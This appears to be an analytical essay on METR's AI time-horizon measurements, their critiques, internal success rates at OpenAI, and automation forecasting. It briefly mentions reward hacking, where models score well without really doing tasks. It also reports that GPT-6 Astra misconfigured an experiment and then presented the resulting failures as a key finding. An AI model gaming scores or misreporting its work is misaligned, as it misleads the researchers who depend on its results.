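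### Why hour-long horizons did not automate hour-long work

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asked why people were still writing their own emails in 2025 if AI could do hour-long tasks, since most emails take less than an hour. Ho gave three reasons.

A horizon depends on the domain. If METR had measured chess instead of software, a similar analysis might have found that computers in the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days. But on OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks with a median length of about two minutes, people scored around 73% and the best AI a little over 40%.

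Second, succeeding half the time is rarely good enough. When METR required 80% success instead of 50%, the horizon fell from an hour to about 15 minutes. The required odds of success rose fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the horizon shrank to a quarter of its length. If that pattern held up to 99% success, or odds of 99:1, the horizon would be about 36 seconds. Ho calls this a naive extrapolation, and METR has too few tasks to check it. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa agrees that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The need for reliability explains little about email, however, since anyone can read a draft before sending it.

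Third, real tasks depend on context. Ho went through emails he had received and asked what an AI would need to answer them. To reply about a possible job, it would have to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To follow up on a project, it would have to know what people had said in an earlier conversation. Like Witten's one-second answer, the ten-minute email is that quick only for someone who already has the relevant knowledge.

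Ho's question still applies to the much stronger models of late 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from the models' ECI scores, with the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six models tested on the organisation's own tasks met its standard for employees.

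Missing context is probably a large part of this gap, and the hardest part to close, because a more capable model doesn't automatically know more about its user. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but Ho thinks people might have to routinely record their in-person conversations to automate email completely, which would create privacy and security problems and require a change in social norms.

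## How time horizons are measured

The METR-style horizons in these comparisons come from a procedure that METR introduced in March 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which each model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. They then fit a line through the best models' horizons to see how fast the horizons grow. METR has kept this basic procedure but has used three task suites so far: TH1 from March 2025, TH1.1 from January 2026 and TH2 from November 2026.

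### Collecting the tasks and timing people

TH1 has 170 tasks from three sources:

| Source | Tasks | Time for a person | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four files (3 seconds) |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended research engineering in machine learning |

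METR wrote the one-step SWAA tasks because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task that long. Without SWAA, the trend could not have gone back to 2019.

A program scores every task. Some tasks are closely related, such as making crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can do one can often do the others. METR therefore groups related tasks into families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

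For HCAST, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work in the same environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. They know little about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

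A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. The arithmetic mean would be two and a half. The geometric mean suits a method that works in doublings, because two hours is one doubling from both one hour and four.

RE-Bench tasks have no fixed end point, since people can always improve their score. METR sets their length at eight hours, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that stopped timing them when they chose an answer.

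People made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. There was still no usable time for 21 HCAST tasks, so METR's researchers estimated how long each would take.

### Running the models

METR gives each model a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Staff choose and adjust the scaffold using a small development set before running the model on the main suite. The model then attempts every task several times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. METR ran about eight attempts per task for the 2025 paper and six by 2026.

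Software and staff then look for reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score without really doing the task. Several reviewers check the suspicious attempts and correct the scores. The whole evaluation takes at least a week or two.

Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, even on tasks with a continuous score. A model that gets most of the way to the human standard on such a task still fails.

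### From success rates to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the model's 50% horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

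METR takes t from the human times and fits h and β to the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The base of the logarithm only changes the units of β. With base 2, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−β).

METR uses the same curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so its results are in hours instead of points on an arbitrary scale. This method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) relaxes that assumption.

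The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. This gives:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a figure chosen for illustration. Then 1.386/0.6 is 2.31 doublings, and 2^2.31 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours. The curve also predicts the model's success at other lengths:

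| Time for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 74% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 42% |
| 134 hours | 20% |

The slope strongly affects horizons at higher success rates. With a slope of 1, the same 27-hour model would have an 80% horizon of 10.3 hours, nearly twice as long. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that paper, horizons of about an hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% imply a slope nearer 0.7.

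Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks than METR has, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a bug, even a perfect model can complete only 99% of them.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on TH1. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

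### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot the best models' horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b × d

Here d is the release date, a is where the line starts, and b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on the data up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse.

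In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. The two rates would be nearly identical if β stayed about the same from model to model, because the 80% horizon would then always be about the same fraction of the 50% horizon.

As a check, METR fitted a line only to models from 2023 onwards, without the SWAA tasks. The line gave a doubling time of 191 days and, when extended backwards, matched the older models well.

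METR calculates the confidence intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and repeating the calculation each time. The intervals therefore account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for errors in the human completion times, which the method treats as exact.

METR is more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon. If a suite contains unusually easy tasks, all the models get horizons that are too long. This raises the whole trend line but has much less effect on its slope.

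### Results from the three suites

| Suite | Make-up | Longest 50% horizon at publication | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 170 tasks, 14 of them 8 hours or longer | 59 minutes | 212 days, for models since 2019 | 3.3 times |
| TH1.1 | 228 tasks, 31 of them 8 hours or longer | 5 hours 20 minutes | 131 days, for models since 2023 | 6.9 times |
| TH2 | New, much longer tasks, mostly with estimated human times | 27 hours | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

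For TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but this changed the horizons only slightly.

The change of tasks had a larger effect. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two sets of models mostly overlapped. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

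On TH2, Kinniment and colleagues estimate time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This description is looser, since 27 hours is about three and a half working days. But with the illustrative slope of 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 40-hour task 42% of the time.

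The doubling times of seven months, 131 days and 3.6 months come from different tasks and different models, so they are weak evidence of a steady acceleration. The fall from 131 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days) is smaller than the 34-day drop that came with the move to TH1.1. On TH1.1, the horizon for models since 2024 was already doubling every 89 days, faster than the TH2 figure.

Comparing periods within one suite gives better evidence of acceleration. As of January 2026, the TH1 doubling time was 196 days for all models since 2019, 165 days for those since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024. Growth seems to have sped up around 2024, but it is much less clear whether it sped up again in 2026.

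METR used a quality bar instead of a time horizon for the AI-designed evaluations, which a program cannot score. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Why longer horizons are harder to measure

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, because the 50% point lies between them. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of long tasks and becomes more uncertain. The table gives estimates on TH1.1. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

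| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. An interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the TH1.1 rate. METR later issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, on the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results.

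Adding long tasks brings the upper limit closer to the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1, and the long tasks added in TH1.1 cut this to 2.3 times. But *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. That is more time than people spent on all of TH1.

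The real cost could be higher still, because METR uses only the times from successful attempts. If people succeeded about half the time, as they did on TH1's longer tasks, getting two usable times would take about four attempts. The cost also grows with the horizon. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, timing the same number of tasks at the new horizon takes ten times as many hours.

METR has therefore relied more and more on estimates of how long tasks take people. In TH1, 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or longer had measured human times, compared with only 5 of 31 in TH1.1. According to Faisal, most of the human times in TH2 are estimates.

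If the estimated task times are twice the true times at every length, all horizons are twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time is still right. Errors that vary with task length are worse because they distort the doubling time. For example, going from a one-hour horizon to 27 hours takes about 4.8 doublings. If the estimate is accurate for the one-hour tasks but the supposed 27-hour tasks really take 13.5 hours, there were only about 3.8 doublings, and the true doubling time is 27% longer than it seems.

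*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, the reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would be an error of this kind.

### Horizons in other domains

METR's comparison with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source software projects, shows how such an error can change a trend. The best models' horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models released in 2024.

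METR suspects that the human times explain the difference. SWE-bench's times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest tasks. Weaker models mostly solve easy tasks, so their estimated horizons were too short, which made later improvement look faster than it was.

Outside software, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. In early 2025, the horizon for software was 40 to 100 times as long as the horizon for visual computer use, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Computer use would take 21 to 27 months to reach software's early 2025 level if its horizon doubled every four months, and three to four years if it doubled every seven months.

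METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software tasks would have a horizon of 16 to 40 minutes on visual computer use if the gap between the two were still the same as in early 2025.

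## What a time horizon does and does not show

METR's figure of 27 hours may be wrong even for METR's own tasks, because of the curve METR fits or the people it timed. Several reanalyses of METR's data bear on this problem. Even if the figure is right for those tasks, it may be a poor guide to ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish some evidence on this, reporting how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside the two companies.

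### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Nguyen and Fithian, of the University of California, Berkeley, used TH1.1 data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a curve whose slope can vary, and estimated its shape from the data.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

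To test the new curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The new curve did better than a METR-style curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 era. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than the latest results.

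Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes or hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to measure ability on its software tasks well, but to express it in slightly distorted hours.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should stay on the straight line. Another flat stretch there would allow horizons to jump with little real improvement, while a steep one would keep them from rising much even as models improved.

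### How far off the hours could be

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that doubling times move by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves are much less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer than those who succeeded.

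A factor of 2.3 in either direction turns a 27-hour horizon into a range of about 12 to 62 hours. That range is wide for somebody deciding what to hand to an AI today. It matters less for forecasting, because a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the latest rate.

Single tasks can also have a large effect near the top of the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker, who put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours and said that adding or removing one task could have made it 8 or 20. Choices in the analysis also matter more there. In a March note, METR (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. An error like that affects the trend, though 20% is only about a third of a doubling.

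The 80% horizon is a less dependable estimate than the 50% horizon because METR's curve has only two parameters and cannot fit high and low success rates separately. METR points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very long tasks, which it completes about 20% of the time. The improvement flattens the curve, which makes the model look less reliable on short tasks.

### The critique in Transformer

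In *Against the METR graph*, published by the news site Transformer, Witkin argues that these problems are too deep to correct. The article covers the original suite, TH1, and criticizes both its tasks and its human completion times.

METR itself had listed ways its tasks are easier than real work. A program can score every task, the environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involve other agents. METR also rated the longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

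Some models may also have seen the answers in training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families that came from HCAST, the largest source of tasks in the suite. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. This is a serious problem for TH1. New tasks, such as those in TH2, should reduce it as long as they stay private.

Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long people take to do the tasks. METR recruited mostly through its staff's professional networks and got roughly three successful times per task. It paid people $50–100 an hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed, so most people could earn more by working slowly. METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25–75% of the time reading the instructions and working out how to submit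 an answer, rather than doing the task.

The usual defence of METR's graph is that the doubling time is still right if all the task times are too long by the same factor. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, because specialists would save many hours on long tasks but could save little on very short ones. The long tasks would then be shorter than METR believes, and horizons would be growing more slowly than the graph shows.

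This is a good argument, but Witkin's own evidence also supports the opposite conclusion. Time spent on instructions inflates the measured length of short tasks the most, so subtracting it would stretch the scale and make growth look faster. Instruction time might also help explain Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, since a 15-minute task may contain little more real work than a 5-minute one. If stronger people did the harder tasks, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test, true growth would also be faster than measured. The critique shows that the doubling time could be wrong, but it doesn't show that METR has exaggerated progress.

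METR did not comment before the article appeared, but it had anticipated part of the criticism in its original paper, where it argued that the trend would matter even if the measurements were off by a factor of 10. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so it would delay any given horizon by nearly two years at the pace METR measured in 2025, or by one year at the latest pace.

One reader objected to Witkin that the graph clearly contains some signal and that METR had found similar trends outside software. In a comment on Transformer's site, Witkin replied that the other benchmarks share METR's faults: many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. If so, the similar trends only weakly confirm METR's result. Work that nobody designed as a test would provide better evidence.

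### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI published such evidence on November 18, 2026. It looked at research tasks that its staff had delegated to coding agents, grouped them into bands by how long they would take a person, and estimated how often the agents finished without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The other two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands.

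| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months.

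The implied 80% horizon hardly moved because success rose proportionally more on long tasks, which made METR's curve flatter. Both 80% figures are also extrapolated from tasks of at least two hours down to about 15 minutes, so they are much less certain than the 50% figures.

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. On the October curve, a task's length would have to double about five times to lower success that much. Unless the monitoring tasks were also far shorter, a single time horizon for "research at OpenAI" hides most of the variation.

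### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

Naam converts models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style time horizons. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, all at 80% success. Google's horizon comes from data in the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon.

A second comparison uses the best AI available on September 1, which has a converted horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam concludes that influential forecasts badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

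One of Naam's three objections is that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert. That cannot explain the whole 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings. When the ECI launched, one doubling corresponded to about five points, so the conversion would have to be wrong by about 25 points, more than the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

The objection weakens the larger ratios. METR's measurement for the best public models, published in November, is about 27 hours at 50% success, while Naam's conversion gives nearly the same length at 80%. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's 2025 paper, METR's 80% figure would be roughly 5.4 hours. That is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 36 times Google's 9 minutes. The factors of 33 and 41 are therefore about right as comparisons with METR, but 133 and 177 are probably several times too high.

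Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Outsiders cannot settle this. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Naam calls this irresponsible and wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. But even a large lead would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models do so much worse inside those companies than their benchmark scores predict.

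The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that is in somebody else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were like this, leaving them out would raise the implied 50% horizon for October from 2.2 to 3.5 hours and the 80% horizon from about 16 to 33 minutes. Naam's ratio for OpenAI would fall by about half. Comparisons at 80% are especially sensitive to this problem, because a small share of impossible tasks can account for most of the failures that an 80% standard allows.

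The two measures also define success differently. METR counts a task as a success if the final result is good enough, whereas OpenAI counts only tasks that nobody interrupted. Researchers may interrupt an agent that would have succeeded, either to save time or because they have changed their minds.

The human times may differ even more. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a handful of software fixes. OpenAI's bands are based on estimates of human effort, and if those estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, METR's 27 hours corresponds to 1.5 to 5.4 hours on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon of 2.2 hours is within that range. Much of the gap could therefore come from whose time each organisation counts, although a handful of fixes is weak evidence for a general conversion.

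### Which tasks people delegate

METR selects the tasks in its tests, but the success rate at OpenAI depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. If they delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, the rate overstates how well agents would do on all of the researchers' work. The gap between benchmarks and research would then be larger than Naam calculates.

As researchers change which tasks they give a model, the success rate can hide progress or suggest progress that hasn't happened. Researchers may trust a better model with harder tasks, which can keep the rate flat even as the model improves. The rate may also rise without any improvement in the model because researchers have learned which tasks suit agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, and The Rundown AI notes that stronger models and better delegation could both explain the increase.

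The cleanest solution would be to run every new model on a fixed sample of past tasks, including ones that researchers kept for themselves. This would turn real work into a benchmark, which could become outdated like any other, but it would distinguish improvements in the models from improvements in how researchers delegate.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's time horizons cover tasks with checkable answers, and much of the training that made AI good at these tasks also relied on checkable answers. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the solutions. The method is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, such as in choosing a research direction.

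Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up from 2024, but it similarly cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

This is why it matters that models did poorly when Kinniment and colleagues tested them on the judgement tasks of designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

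OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November report had similar complaints, criticising the agents' judgement and the amount of "AI slop" they produced. But there are signs of improvement. The researchers attributed the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed to people, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Epoch AI tested this kind of work more directly by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round. Graders used the same list of requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

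A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work, because the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of these pieces of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. If an agent runs an experiment correctly but cannot tell a finding from a mistake in the set-up, a researcher still has to check everything.

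None of the six models in the November round, including Anthropic's best, met the employee standard either. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the ECI. This gives some support to the first two objections to Naam, because the ECI doesn't capture a large difference in practical ability, and that difference favours Anthropic.

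The absence of any passes understates progress, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. Before the October results, it dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. A test made up only of unsolved tasks will keep producing failures however much work AI takes over. Scores on the remaining tasks and the number of tasks removed are better measures of progress.

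### What survives

The trend is the most secure of the three things people take from METR's chart, but only as a description of the past. Reanalyses with different curves and different human completion times barely change it, and OpenAI's internal data also show rapid growth. Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four plausible growth models to the TH1.1 data. All four fit the past about equally well and give similar results for it, but their forecasts differ greatly. Extending the straight line is therefore an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

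The level of a time horizon is accurate to within about a factor of 10, provided that it is described correctly. A 27-hour horizon can be defended as "software tasks with checkable answers that would take a newcomer 27 hours, completed half the time", but not as "three days of an employee's work", because an employee already knows the project and has to succeed far more than half the time. For decisions about delegation, a company's own records are more useful than METR's figure.

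A time horizon does not show how general a system is. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates METR-style horizons for a collection of mathematical programming problems. It treats them as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the benchmark's tasks and human baseline.

Much other work may not have a meaningful time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian cite research by Mertens and colleagues, who found that the time a task takes a human was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If AI is about as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a ten-hour one, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time could fall almost anywhere. Lee adds that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. For work like that,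 a forecaster has to ask which tasks AI can do, because task length is a poor guide to this.

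## Forecasting automation task by task

An automation curve shows the share of a stated set of tasks that AI can do, or does, in each year. To forecast one, somebody lists the tasks, gives each a weight, such as the hours people spend on it, and estimates the probability that AI will be able to do it by each year. The expected share automated by year t is then:

expected share = w₁p₁(t) + … + wₙpₙ(t)

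The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, and p₁(t) to pₙ(t) are the probabilities for the n tasks. Suppose a surveyor spends 60% of the week writing reports, 30% checking figures and 10% visiting buildings. If the chances that AI can do these by 2030 are 90%, 80% and 10%, the expected share is 0.54 + 0.24 + 0.01, or 79%.

### Why the last task comes so late

The automation curve can be close to 100% while full automation is still unlikely. If ten tasks of equal weight each have a 90% chance of being automatable by 2030, the expected share of automatable tasks is 90%. If the tasks are also independent, the chance that AI can do all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

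That second number depends on how the tasks are correlated, while the first does not:

| How the ten tasks are related | Expected share by 2030 | Chance that all ten are automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one will hold out, but nobody knows which | 90% | 0% |
| Independent | 90% | 35% |
| 80% chance of fast progress (99% per task), 20% chance of slow progress (54% per task) | 90% | 72% |
| All succeed or fail together | 90% | 90% |

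The tasks are probably positively correlated, because the same models do many of them and a fall in investment would delay them all. Correlation makes full automation by 2030 more likely but the share of tasks automated less certain. AI has a 93% chance of being able to do at least eight of the ten tasks if they are independent, but a 10% chance of being able to do none if they succeed or fail together. A forecast of "90% by 2030" should therefore come with a range.

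Suppose that, from the start of 2026, each task that AI cannot yet automate has a 50% chance of becoming automatable in any four-year period. The expected share of automatable tasks reaches 50% at the start of 2030. With ten independent tasks, the chance that all are automatable does not reach 50% until 2041, when the expected share is 93%. With a thousand tasks, that takes until about 2068. These dates all assume the same pace of AI progress, so a person can consistently expect half of all tasks to be automatable by 2030 and the rest to take decades more.

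### What AI could do, what people use it for, and what it does alone

"Automated" may mean that AI can do a task, that people use AI for it, or that AI does it without help, and each meaning has its own curve.

Robots can be able to do a task long before they are cheap enough to be used for it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Each year, robots have also become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. At that rate, the remaining quarter would halve every 34 years but never reach zero.

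Software is much cheaper to adopt, but use still lags. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers about the tasks they use AI for. They found adoption "widespread but shallow": AI has reached many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Exposure scores, which estimate how suitable a task is for AI, explained only part of the difference in adoption between tasks. A forecast of use therefore also needs evidence about prices, habits and rules.

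AI companies have many chat records, which researchers can use instead of surveys, but Bick and colleagues warn that methods based on these records tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. The records also overrepresent a few kinds of work. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks among conversations with its chatbot, yet the ten most common made up 24% of the sample. In just over half of conversations, users were learning, revising or getting feedback, so AI was helping them with the task rather than replacing them.

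To measure what machines can do without human help, Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, proposes asking how much output would fall if all the people were removed. In every major sector of the economy, the answer has always been 100%. Modern farms have excellent machines, but the machines would produce nothing without farmers. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could first produce anything on their own, however badly. A sector could therefore have a high share of automated tasks and still produce nothing without people.

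### How economic models use the curve

Economists use automation curves to ask how fast AI could transform the economy once it starts doing a substantial share of the work. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to AI and could do so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone doing those tasks.

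The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% could come from a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

The basic calculation is distance divided by speed. Distance is the extra "effective compute" needed to train the more capable AI, and speed is how quickly developers increase it:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

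Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) more effective compute than 20% automation, though he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible. Spending and human research would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so going from 20% to full automation would take about eight years.

In a fuller simulation, adding more bottlenecks raised that estimate to 12 years, but letting AI speed up research on chips and algorithms cut it to five. Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different assumptions, and the median fell to about three years. One reason is that the distance cannot be huge if AGI turns out to be easy to train. Another is that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI would already be doing most of that research when the three years began.

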